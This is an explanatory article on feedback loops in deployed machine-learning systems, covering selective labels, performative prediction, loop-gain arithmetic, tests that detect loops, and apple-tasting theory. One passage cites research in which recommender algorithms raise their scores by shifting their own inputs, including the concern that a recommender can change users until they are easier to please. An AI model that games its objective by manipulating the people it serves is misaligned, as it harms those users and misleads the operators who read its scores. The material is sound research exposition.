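# Feedback loops between deployed AI systems and their environments

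## How a deployed system changes the data it receives

A deployed AI system is in a feedback loop with its environment when its actions change the data it later receives. The environment is everything outside the system that its actions can affect and that supplies its data, such as customers, patients, drivers, a market or other companies' software. Most machine learning trains a model on recorded cases and treats them as draws from a fixed source that the model cannot influence. This assumption works well enough for weather forecasting but poorly for lending, medicine and trading, where people act on the predictions and the next batch of data contains the results of their actions.

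A card-fraud filter scores payments and blocks the risky ones. The outcome of a case, also called its label, is what turned out to be true of it, such as whether the payment was fraudulent. A false rejection is a good case that the filter blocked, such as a traveller's genuine hotel bill, and a false acceptance is a bad case that it let through. When the filter lets a thief's payment through, the card's owner usually complains and the bank records a fraud. But when it blocks an honest payment, the bank's records show only a rejection that looks the same as the correct ones.

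An automated trading program can affect the price data used to train its next version. If the program predicts that a share will rise over the next ten minutes and buys it, the purchase tends to push the price up, an effect traders call market impact. Some of the rise that follows may therefore be caused by the purchase, but the price history doesn't show how much. An engineer who trains the next version on that history risks overrating the signal behind the prediction.

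FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on the companion site of a control engineering textbook, defines feedback as an interaction in which systems influence each other. The systems form a closed loop when their connections make a cycle, and an open loop when something breaks that cycle. A spam filter trained once on mail that predates it runs in an open loop, and retraining it on mail it has already sorted closes the loop. Feedback can be useful, and thermostats and cruise control depend on it. But engineers designed those loops, whereas the loop around a payment filter is usually a side effect.

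### Three routes from an action to later data

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), Pagan, Baumann and colleagues modeled automated decision-making as a chain of blocks, from a person's arrival to the final decision, and asked which blocks the decision could alter. They identified five kinds of feedback loop and checked the list against 24 papers. For finding a loop in a working system, the five can be grouped by what the system's action does: it determines whether anyone sees the outcome, changes the outcome itself, or changes which inputs arrive next.

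A system's decisions can determine which outcomes are recorded. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, so the applicants it rejects never enter the training data with an outcome attached. Statisticians call such data selectively labelled. Pagan and colleagues give parallels in hiring, where an employer learns about the skills of the people it hired, and in policing, where police register crime in the districts they patrol. They also note that this loop is absent if every case enters the data with its outcome regardless of the decision, even though the dataset still grows and the model still changes.

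When doctors act on a prediction about a patient, the outcome they record is partly a result of that prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon return after discharge. A high risk score prompts preventive care, the patient stays at home, and the record shows a high-risk patient who did not return. Retraining on that record lowers the estimated risk for similar patients, and if the hospital then withdraws the extra care, some of them will return. The other model predicts death. A high risk score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, as predicted. The recorded outcomes make the first, self-negating prediction look less accurate than it was and the second, self-fulfilling one look more accurate, so high accuracy against such records is weak evidence for any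 model that doctors act on.

A bank's prediction that a borrower will default can also make default more likely, because the bank may charge a higher interest rate when it sees a high risk. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) suggests that the bank could handle this by predicting default at a given interest rate, which means recording the rate it charges as an input. The paper treats customers who rearrange their finances to suit the model as a harder problem.

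Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a crowd leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. A navigation service recommends a small cross-country road, many drivers follow the advice, and the road fills up. The service's next traffic readings come from a jam it helped to create. The recommendation also changes the travel times the service was trying to predict. Real cases often combine more than one kind of feedback in this way.

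Inputs can also change because people stop using the system. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that work badly for non-native speakers. Those speakers give up on the product, later recordings come mostly from native speakers, and the next model works even less well for non-native speakers. They also simulated a similar process on a recommendation platform with 1,000 users, 504 of them from a group with less interest in the promoted item. Users who received no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to belong to whichever group was already larger. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but the result depends mostly on assumptions about who leaves and who joins, so it is weak evidence about any actual platform.

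A feedback loop can spread an error or correct it, depending on the data the system gets back. In another of their simulations, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation produced new evidence of what users wanted, and after 50,000 steps the underestimate had almost disappeared.

Lending can involve all three routes at once. When a lender rejects an applicant, it cannot observe whether that person would have repaid the loan. The interest rate it charges affects whether borrowers repay, and a reputation for refusing certain applicants discourages others from applying. Correcting for one route does not correct for the others. For example, a lender that discovers how its rejected applicants would have fared still does not know how its interest rates affected the people it accepted.

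### Change that would have happened anyway

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Practitioners call any change in the data over time drift. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish drift from outside, such as an ageing patient population, from drift that the model's own deployment causes, such as a triage system that alters when patients arrive. Drift comes from outside if the data would have changed in the same way had the operator left the system switched off or kept the old version running.

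A single time series seldom shows whether a deployed model caused a change in its data. If the fraud rate among payments accepted by a filter falls by a third over a year, fraudsters may have moved to another country's banks for their own reasons, the filter may have driven them away, or it may be catching more of them than before. The right response depends on the cause. Retraining on newer data brings the model closer to current conditions if the change came from outside. But if the model caused the change, each retrained version can cause another, and an operator who treats this as ordinary drift may retrain more often without ever catching up.

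In Fybish and Susnjak's triage example, the mix of patients shifts, but the same symptoms still indicate the same illnesses. By contrast, preventive care after discharge changes the link between a patient's characteristics and readmission, so a model can make wrong predictions even about patients who look exactly like those it learned from.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave the name "auto-induced distributional shift" to cases where an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. It also raised the concern that a recommender can score better by changing its users until they are easier to please, as well as by finding what they like. In a toy model of content recommendation, strong meta-learners (algorithms in which an outer process tunes how an inner one learns) improved their scores by shifting their own inputs. A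 feedback loop can therefore contaminate a system's data and, under some training methods, also become a way for the system to score well.

### Loop gain

How much a feedback loop matters depends largely on its gain, *g*, which is the size of the error that returns to the system after one round, per unit of initial error. Suppose a payment filter overstates the fraud rate at ticket sellers by one percentage point. It blocks more of their payments, the bank's database records every blocked payment as fraud, and the next version is trained on the inflated count. If this makes the next version overstate the rate by half a point, *g* is 0.5.

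An initial error *e* returns as *ge*, then as *g*²*e*, and so on. Call the total *T*:

*T* = *e* + *ge* + *g*²*e* + *g*³*e* + …

Everything after the first term is *g* times the whole series, so *T* = *e* + *gT*, and therefore *T* = *e*/(1 − *g*) if the terms shrink. The same formula applies when a fault adds a new error at every retraining. With *g* at 0.5, the filter's overstatement climbs from 1 point to 1.5, then 1.75, and settles at 2.

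| Loop gain | What returns in the next three rounds, per unit of error | Total, with the original error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 10 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | no limit |
| −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | about 0.67 |
| −1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | swings ever wider |

Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, derives the same expression for the climate, though he calls *g* the feedback factor and uses "gain" for the multiplier 1/(1 − *g*). He corrects the common mistake of assuming that positive feedback always runs away. When *g* is between 0 and 1, the loop amplifies an error and then settles. But the multiplier rises steeply as *g* approaches 1, so an operator who estimates the loop gain *g* at 0.9, give or take 0.05, knows only that the multiplier is between about 7 and 20.

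The combined effect of several feedback loops is easy to misjudge. In Roe's example, one feedback alone multiplies a response by 1.5 and another alone doubles it, but together they multiply it by 6. This is because their feedback factors, 1/3 and 1/2, add up to 5/6, and the response is multiplied by 1/(1 − 5/6). By the same arithmetic, two loops that would each double an error on their own have a combined loop gain of 1, so the error grows without limit. This is a good reason to look for every loop before judging any one of them tolerable.

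At a loop gain of 1 or more, the formula stops applying, and the error grows until something outside the simple model stops it. Roe makes this point about physical systems, but it also applies to deployed AI systems, where a trader runs out of money or a filter ends up blocking everything. Pagan and colleagues add that such a limit can leave a loop stable. The stable result may still be unacceptable, as it is when a filter blocks everything.

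When *g* is negative, the error changes sign each round. The navigation service overstates the appeal of the side road, drivers crowd onto it, and the next reading makes the main road look better than it will be once everyone has switched back. These swings die down if *g* is between 0 and −1, but if it is below −1, each correction overshoots by more than the last. Roe's equation, which describes where a system comes to rest, gives strong damping for a feedback factor of −4, but a system that corrects itself once a round using old readings would never reach that resting point. For this reason, Pagan and colleagues warn that negative feedback does not guarantee stability. They also point out that a system can switch between positive and negative feedback as conditions change, so a loop gain measured under one set of conditions may not hold under others.

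### From public forecasts to machine learning

Economists studied this problem long before machine learning existed. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a forecast published with authority would change the economic activity it described and so make itself wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani responded to him in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in work on election polls. They distinguished private predictions, which influence nothing, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction could still come true.

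They concluded that a published forecast can match the outcome it influences if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast and both stay within bounds. Suppose a candidate would win 40% of the vote if voters believed a poll that put her at 0%, and 60% if they believed one that put her at 100%, with her share rising linearly in between. A published forecast of 50% then produces a vote of 50%. The loop gain is 0.2, since each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to her vote, and 40/(1 − 0.2) = 50. The response doesn't have to be linear. If the result is plotted against the forecast, with both axes running from 0% to 100%, any continuous curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

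Forecasters may be unable to find such a forecast even though it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster would have to know people's whole response to the forecast, including how far they believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a market with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 result refutes the claim that public forecasting is impossible in principle, but it gives forecasters little practical help.

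*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to list the maintenance problems that build up after a model is deployed. In a direct feedback loop, a model influences the choice of its own future training data. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, if one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews, improving either changes what users click on in both. The two systems may even belong to different companies, as when a bug in one stock-prediction model alters the trades of another. Neither company could find that loop by reading its own code. Loops are also harder to notice when they work slowly, as they may when engineers seldom update the model. The paper presents these points as engineering judgement and does not measure any loops.

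Machine-learning theory took up the subject in 2020 with the first version of *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021). The title became the name for prediction in which deploying the model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. One of the paper's examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on a visible feature and partly on the model's score. If both influences are set to 0.2, a model that starts at 0 moves to 0.2 at its first training, then to 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to 0.25, which is 0.2/(1 − 0.2), where the 0.2 in the denominator is the loop gain.

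Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that economists in the 1950s studied one central forecast of one aggregate number, whereas a deployed model makes a separate prediction about each person and can change people's characteristics as well as their outcomes. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however often the operator deploys it and whatever came before. Spammers who remember last month's filter violate that assumption. Kehrenberg and colleagues survey later versions of the theory in which the environment's response can depend on its past.

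## Testing whether a system affects its own data

To find a feedback loop, engineers first list every place the system's output goes. Suppose a bank scores 10,000 online shops each week for fraud risk, from 0 to 100. The score goes to the filter that blocks payments, to the investigators who choose which shops to examine, and to the team that sets fees. The bank's engineers follow each path until it ends or reaches one of the system's inputs or training labels. Investigators look harder at high-scoring shops and find frauds that they would have missed at shops with lower scores, and the number of confirmed frauds is one of next week's inputs. Higher fees may drive honest shops to another bank, which changes the mix of shops that remain. A copy of the score in a report that nobody acts on does not create a feedback loop.

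*Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) recommends checking whether the system gets its data from the people who rely on its predictions, and then estimating how many of them follow the predictions and how closely.

The engineers can test a path on the list by switching it off for a random share of shops and comparing later scores. But as Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2014) point out in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, this test works only for paths that someone has thought of, so it can miss hidden loops between systems. Their method changes the system's output slightly and checks whether the data it later receives changes in response, so it can detect feedback through any path.

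### Why ordinary logs mislead

A shop that scores high this week will usually score high next week, even if the bank never used the scores, because risky shops tend to stay risky. The correlation between successive scores is therefore not evidence of a loop.

Controlling for the shop's characteristics doesn't solve the problem if the model is deterministic (the same inputs always give the same score). The logs then contain no two identical shops with different scores, so an analyst can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the inputs. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that in general such logs are not enough to work out how predictions affect outcomes, even when they record every prediction.

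Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, warn that comparing the outcomes of cases the model labelled risky with those of cases it labelled safe often suggests an effect where there is none. A good classifier sorts cases into groups that differ, so their outcomes would differ even if nobody acted on the labels.

### Adding noise to live predictions

Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between the model's next prediction and the one it would have made if it had never published any. Nobody can observe the second prediction, so they create random differences between cases instead:

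1. Compute each shop's score, add a small random number to it, and publish the sum. Store both parts.
2. A week later, compute the shops' new scores in the usual way.
3. Estimate what each new score should be, given last week's score before the noise, and subtract this estimate.
4. Fit a line to what remains, with last week's noise on the horizontal axis.

A random number generator chose the noise, so nothing about a shop can explain it. If shops that drew positive noise tend to have higher scores a week later, the published score must have influenced the data. The slope of the line is the covariance of noise and later score, divided by the variance of the noise. Its standard error is

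*s* / (*σ*√*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of what remains after step 3, *σ* is that of the noise, and *n* is the number of cases.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the later score moves by 0.3 points per point of noise, and *s* is 5. With 10,000 shops, the standard error is 5/(1 × 100) = 0.05, so the effect is six standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a result that extreme about twice in a billion tests. The slope of 0.3 is also an estimate of the loop gain over one week, with a 95% range of about 0.2 to 0.4.

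Step 3 removes variation unrelated to the noise. If the new scores have a standard deviation of 10 and last week's scores explain three-quarters of their variance, the remainder has a standard deviation of 5. Without this step, the standard error would be 0.10, and the same effect would be only three standard errors from zero.

Smaller noise disturbs the bank's work less but needs many more cases:

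| Noise (standard deviation) | Shops | Standard error | Effect of 0.3, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 6 |

A straight line describes many loops poorly. If investigators visit only shops that score above 80, a point of noise can trigger a visit to a shop that scores 79.5 but not to one that scores 20. Wager and colleagues therefore also fit a curve that can bend and jump. The curve shows how feedback varies with the score but not the overall level of feedback, so if publishing the scores raises every shop's next score by the same amount, the method won't detect it.

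Their search-engine pilot tested the calculation on simulated feedback. A search engine was about to connect one of its classifiers more closely to other predictive systems, and the team wanted an early warning of bad loops. They used the real classifier and roughly 100,000 of its logged cases, fitting the model on half the cases and simulating feedback on the other half. The simulation had about six rules, each of which raised a feature in the next period if that feature was already high and the published score was above zero. The team ran five simulated periods, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the classifier's log-odds scale.

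The estimated curve had roughly the right shape, including a jump at zero, although the rules broke the method's assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. However, the team had specified in the fitting procedure where the jump was expected. The pilot is decent evidence that the estimator works on realistic data, but it can't be used to determine whether the live classifier had a loop, because the team wrote the feedback themselves.

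### Randomizing the whole prediction

Gower-Winter and Krempl replace the prediction altogether. A lender, for instance, could label applicants "high risk" or "low risk" by coin flip, charge each the usual interest rate for that label, and compare default rates. If *a* and *b* are the true default rates under the two labels, their formula for the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

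*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

For rates of 10% and 12%, the formula gives about 1,880 cases per group. With groups of that size, an average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases.

They also applied the test to records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (*p* = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's (*p* = 0.87). The men's effect was small and clicks were rare, so the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records.

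### Using variation that already exists

Many systems contain randomness that their operators don't use. A chatbot can answer the same question in several ways, and *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) treats each answer as an experiment on one user. The operator also has to log an answer that the user could have received but didn't, and how likely that answer was relative to the one shown. For some chatbots this takes one extra request to the model, which needn't happen while the user waits. The operator can then use the logs to test whether, say, friendlier answers keep people talking for longer, but must still check whether those longer conversations become training data.

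Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify two situations in which an operator can use logs to detect the effect of predictions without randomness. The first is when predictions come in steps. If a lender charges one rate below a cut-off and another above it, borrowers just either side of the cut-off are nearly alike, so a sudden change in defaults there suggests that the rate affects defaults. The second is when the deployed model is a much more complex function of the inputs than the real relationship between inputs and outcomes. Both require recorded predictions and assumptions about the true relationship that the operator can't fully check with the same logs.

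*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) uses outside shocks, such as a news event that suddenly changes what people watch. The platform's reaction to the shock supplies the variation needed for the test. The general result requires shocks in two successive periods, a platform that responds to them, and users whose behaviour depends only on the recent past. It also assumes that each shock is independent of the last, which would not hold during a long-running fashion. The method needs a lot of data. A simulated recommender with 751 time steps produced too little to account fully for a user's last three ratings, because 4 of the 27 combinations of ratings never occurred together with the recommendation under study. Operators who can add noise to their own platform should do that instead, but outside investigators can't and may have no alternative to using shocks.

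### Looking for loops in a stream of data

Ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm when incoming data changes. They add no noise, but they can't identify the cause of the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested two of them on simulated streams in which the model's predictions made similar cases more common. ADWIN, which monitored the input features, detected all but the weakest loops when paired with a simple threshold model. DDM, which responds to a rise in the model's error rate, detected none, because these loops didn't make the model less accurate.

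Such detectors also miss a loop that has settled. Once the model and its data reach equilibrium, the data stop changing, even though they would look different without the model. A noise test can still find this loop because it measures how the data respond to the noise rather than whether they are changing.

CheckerBoard, a detector from the same team, replaces the model's predictions with assigned labels. It divides the range of an input into blocks, gives every case in a block the same label, and swaps the labels after a set number of cases. If cases become more common in the blocks with a particular label, and the increase moves when the labels swap, the labels are probably the cause. This assumes that the feedback takes effect before the next swap and that outside changes don't happen to follow the same schedule.

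CheckerBoard mostly handled outside drift well in simulations, but it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without a loop, far above its 1% significance threshold. On real datasets with simulated loops added, it worked for loan and water-quality data but failed completely for card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. This is a serious weakness because fraud detection is one of the obvious uses. CheckerBoard also requires the operator to mislabel some cases on purpose, which may do more harm than adding a little noise to a score.

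Khritankov suggests checking for a feedback loop by monitoring a simple baseline model, which takes little effort. The baseline shouldn't keep improving on its own, so a steady rise in its score may be a warning sign. He simulated a website that estimates house prices and retrains on recent sales. Some buyers and sellers ignored the estimate, while others settled on a price close to it. As these prices entered the training data, the model's score on held-out sales rose towards a perfect 1.0, because it was increasingly predicting its own earlier estimates. The effect was strongest when most people used the site and stayed close to its estimates. A rising score is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence by itself, since prices may have become easier to predict. Khritankov also conjectures a mathematical condition for such a loop to exist, but doesn't prove it.

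### Telling the system's effect from outside change

Real data usually change for both reasons at once. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data at time *t*, after the operator deploys model *θ*, as a mixture:

*D*ₜ(*θ*) = (1 − *α*ₜ)*D*(*θ*) + *α*ₜ*P*ₜ

*D*(*θ*) is the part that responds to the model, *P*ₜ is the part that changes for outside reasons, and *α*ₜ is the share that *P*ₜ makes up. The analysis takes *α*ₜ as given rather than estimating it, and an operator with a single deployed model can't determine it from the data either.

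Deploying two versions at the same time helps. Lee and Zrnic consider giving slightly different models to two halves of a population as a way to improve the model, but the same split can help to separate causes. Both halves experience the same outside events, so *P*ₜ cancels when we subtract one from the other:

*D*ₜ(*θ*₁) − *D*ₜ(*θ*₂) = (1 − *α*ₜ)[*D*(*θ*₁) − *D*(*θ*₂)]

Suppose a bank's fraud rate was 0.30% in January, and by June it was 0.25% among customers under the old filter and 0.20% among those under a new one. If the bank assigned customers at random and the gap is too large to be due to chance, switching filters caused the 0.05-percentage-point difference. The comparison doesn't explain why the rate also fell under the old filter. To measure the effect of having any filter at all, the bank would need a group without one.

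The mixture also affects retraining. For a model that predicts an average, an outside share of *α* multiplies the loop gain by 1 − *α*, so a gain of 1.2, which would make errors grow without limit, falls to 0.9 if a quarter of the data is unaffected by the model. But the outside part may itself keep changing, and then the best fit changes between rounds of retraining. Lee and Zrnic simulated both cases with credit data on 30,000 people. A larger outside share helped retraining stay close to the best fit for the data it produced when the outside part was fixed, but hurt when the outside part jumped at random each round.

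### Effects that a test can miss

A weekly comparison can't detect an effect that takes three months. Cardholders may report fraud long after the payment, and fraudsters need time to learn what a filter lets through. The bank can keep its record of the noise and compare it with scores from later weeks, but other influences accumulate in the meantime. Similarly, longer CheckerBoard trials give slow loops time to appear but also allow more outside changes.

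The test leaves out people whom the system never scores. If a shop owner hears that the bank is harsh on ticket sellers and never applies, there is no later score to compare with any noise. Effects that spread between cases are also hard to detect. When the bank retrains its model, noise in one shop's score can alter the scores of all the others, and a comparison between shops misses any change they share. Such spillovers can even make a harmful change look beneficial. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) reports a field experiment on the video platform Weixin Channels in which a simple comparison showed a significant benefit from a new algorithm, although its true effect was significantly negative. Varying the output for whole regions would catch more of these effects, but it leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

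Adding noise can also do too much harm. Changing a shop's risk score by a point does little damage, but randomly changing a cancer diagnosis could kill someone. If the largest error matters most, Wager and colleagues suggest adding or subtracting one small fixed amount instead of drawing from a bell curve, which occasionally produces large values. Gower-Winter and Krempl say it may be wrong to deploy a model if its effects are subtle, experiments are too expensive or unethical, and no other method can detect those effects. An operator at least shouldn't be reassured when a weak test finds no effect. With noise of 0.1 and 10,000 shops, a measured slope of zero has a 95% range of about −1 to 1, which includes loops strong enough to multiply an error tenfold.

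## Why a filter that discards its rejects cannot learn its mistakes

All the tests above need later data about the cases a system has handled. A filter that discards its rejects gets no such data about them. Suppose a mail filter receives 10,000 messages, delivers 7,000 and deletes 3,000. Recipients complain about 140 of the delivered messages, and we assume for simplicity that they report all the spam they get. The operator can then fill in only one row of this table:

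| | Good mail | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered (7,000) | 6,860 | 140 |
| Deleted (3,000) | ? | ? |

As with blocked card payments, the log doesn't show which of the deleted messages were good. The operator knows that 2% of delivered mail is spam, but the filter may have deleted between 0% and 30% of the good mail and between 0% and 96% of the spam. Its overall accuracy is between 69% and 99%. Another million messages wouldn't narrow these ranges, because the deleted messages would still be unlabeled. Making the filter stricter usually lowers the 2%, so an operator who tunes the filter to reduce that figure will tend to delete more good mail.

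The filter's data have selective labels, just as a lender's do. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing the problem for machine learning in 2017, and traces verification bias, a closely related problem in medicine, to Begg and Greenes in 1983. Doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill, so a study of only those patients can give a wrong estimate of how well a cheaper test works on everyone else. Courts have the same problem with bail. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, nobody can observe whether a defendant the judge kept in jail would have returned for trial.

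*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that exist only if the case is accepted. For example, a deleted message was either spam or not, and someone who had kept a copy could check, but a loan the bank never made has no repayment record to find.

Selective labels can mislead a model even when nobody reacts to it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a fixed population in which every applicant is good but the model accepts only the 10% with a certain feature. Because all the accepted applicants turn out well, training on them alone pushes the model's reliance on that feature to the maximum, while training on all applicants would set it to zero.

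### A filter that blocks senders for good

Suppose a filter sorts senders into types, such as online shops or charities, and starts undecided about each. It delivers each type's mail and counts the spam and the good messages. Once a type has sent more spam than good mail, the filter blocks that type permanently.

Assume that each message of a given type is spam with probability *p*, independently of the others. The filter's count of spam minus good mail is then a random walk that starts at 0 and, with each message, goes up by one with probability *p* or down by one with probability 1 − *p*. The filter blocks the type when the count reaches +1. Let *h* be the probability that the filter ever blocks the type.

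If the first message is spam, the filter blocks the type at once. If it is good, the count falls to −1 and must later climb two steps. Each step up is the same problem as the original one, so the chance of climbing both is *h*². Therefore

*h* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*h*²

This equation has two solutions, *h* = 1 and *h* = *p*/(1 − *p*). When *p* is above one half, the second exceeds 1 and can't be a probability, so a block is certain. When *p* is below one half, the second solution is the smaller one, and it is the right one. The chance of a block within *n* messages is 0 when *n* is 0, and the equation's right-hand side limits how far it can rise with each further message. Substituting a value below *p*/(1 − *p*) into that side always gives another value below it, so the chance never exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*).

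For a type whose mail is 20% spam, *h* is 0.2/0.8, or one in four. For a type with 80% spam, it is 1.

| Spam in the type's mail | Chance of a permanent block | Chance if the filter waits for a lead of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 0.015% |
| 20% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 40% | 67% | 30% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

Running the filter for longer doesn't help, because wrong blocks happen early and are permanent. For the 20% type, the chance of a block is 20% after one message and 23.2% after three, so most wrong blocks happen because the first message is spam. Types that escape an early block build up a growing surplus of good mail over spam, and their risk of being blocked soon becomes negligible. The filter therefore keeps collecting evidence about the types it rightly trusted but gets no further evidence about those it wrongly blocked. If it received the outcome of every message, blocked or not,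 the chance of finding more spam than good mail from a 20% type after 100 messages would be less than one in a billion.

The filter does correct the opposite error, which is letting spam through. Each piece of spam it delivers counts against the sender, so it blocks an 80% type after only 1.7 messages on average.

Waiting for a larger lead makes wrong blocks rarer, as the last column shows. The count must climb three steps there, so the chance of a wrong block is *h*³. But the filter then delivers an average of five messages from each 80% type before blocking it, and no finite lead reduces the chance of a wrong block to zero. A type that sends spam for a week because someone hacked its accounts may also stay blocked long after it recovers.

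An auditor who reads the filter's log will find nothing wrong, because the filter stops recording a type's mail once it blocks that type. Every blocked type had sent more spam than good mail when the filter blocked it, and for most of the types blocked by mistake, the log contains only one message, which was spam.

### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied the general problem in 2000 under the name apple tasting. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, describe it as a game of *T* rounds. In each round, the learner looks at an apple and either tastes it or throws it away. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is throwing away a good one. The learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For a mail filter, delivering a message corresponds to tasting an apple.

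When rejecting an item reveals the outcome and accepting it does not, the hidden mistakes are wrong acceptances rather than wrong rejections. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) gives the example of a card company that investigates suspicious payments and lets the rest through. Investigating is the "taste", the action that reveals the outcome, so the company gets no immediate information about the frauds it misses.

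In the simplest version of the game, some rule in a known set always separates good apples from rotten ones. Take a learner that would make at most *M*₊ false acceptances and *M*₋ false rejections if it saw every outcome. Helmbold and his co-authors showed how to convert it into an apple taster whose expected number of mistakes is at most

*M*₊ + 2√(*TM*₋)

The conversion uses randomness. To see why this helps, suppose that with probability *ε* the learner tastes an apple it would otherwise throw away. It then discovers a fraction *ε* of its false rejections. It needs to discover at most *M*₋ of them to correct its rule, so it makes about *M*₋/*ε* in all. The extra tasting adds at most *εT* mistakes. The total is smallest when *ε* = √(*M*₋/*T*), where it equals 2√(*TM*₋).

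If *M*₊ is 10 and *M*₋ is 25, a learner facing 10,000 apples should taste 5% of those it would otherwise reject, and it is then bounded at 1,010 mistakes, or about 10% of the apples. With a million apples it should taste 0.5%, and the bound is 10,010 mistakes, or about 1%. A learner that saw every outcome would make at most 35 mistakes in either case. Hidden outcomes therefore raise the bound considerably, but a learner that keeps tasting at random can push its error rate towards zero as the number of apples grows.

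Some of these mistakes are unavoidable. If no deterministic learner with full feedback can stay below both *M*₊ false acceptances and *M*₋ false rejections, then every apple taster's expected number of mistakes is at least ½ min(½√(*TM*₋), *M*₊) on some sequence.

Raman and colleagues proved that when some rule is always right, the number of mistakes an apple taster makes must follow one of three patterns as *T* grows: it stays constant, grows like √*T*, or grows in proportion to *T*. With full feedback, only the constant and proportional patterns occur. In one of their examples, apples come in endlessly many kinds and all but one kind are good. The learner tastes everything, bites into the rotten kind once, and never errs again. In another, only one kind is good. A learner with full feedback again needs just one mistake, but an apple taster may throw the good kind away many times without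 noticing, and its mistakes grow like √*T*. Learning is therefore harder for a filter when good cases are rare than when bad cases are rare.

Real mail is noisier, since no rule about sender types is always right. A learner's regret is the number of extra mistakes it makes compared with the best single rule. Raman and colleagues showed that a learner in this case can keep its expected regret below 3√(*LT* log *T*), which settled a question the 2000 paper had left open. Here *L*, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes a worst-case sequence can force on the best learner with full feedback when some rule is always right.

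The sender filter does much worse than this. For a single type and two rules, "deliver everything" and "block everything", *L* is 1, and the bound over a million messages is about 11,000 extra mistakes. If 20% of the type's mail is spam, the filter has a one-in-four chance of blocking the type, in which case it makes 0.6 extra mistakes per message. Its expected regret over a million messages is therefore about 150,000, and grows in proportion to the number of messages.

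Random tasting can also be more selective. Grant and Leslie study Thompson sampling, in which the learner picks one plausible rule at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. The learner often tastes apples it is unsure about, but rarely those that almost every plausible rule would reject. They prove that its average regret grows no faster than √(*dT* log *T*), where *d* is the number of features describing each apple. They note that the guarantee for the 2000 conversion worsens in proportion to the number of different apples that can occur, which makes it useless when no two messages are alike. Their own guarantee assumes that logistic regression, a standard statistical model, correctly links appearance to quality, and their experiments used simulated data.

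### Tasting without randomness

Apart from a few special cases, every apple taster before 2025 relied on randomness. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gave the first widely applicable method that doesn't. When only one kind of apple is good, a simple version counts how often the learner has thrown away each kind and tastes a kind when its count reaches √*T*. The learner therefore throws away at most about √*T* good apples before it finds the good kind. Each wasted taste comes after √*T* refusals, so there are at most about √*T* of those too. When many rules disagree about each apple, the full method replaces the separate counts with a weighted vote.

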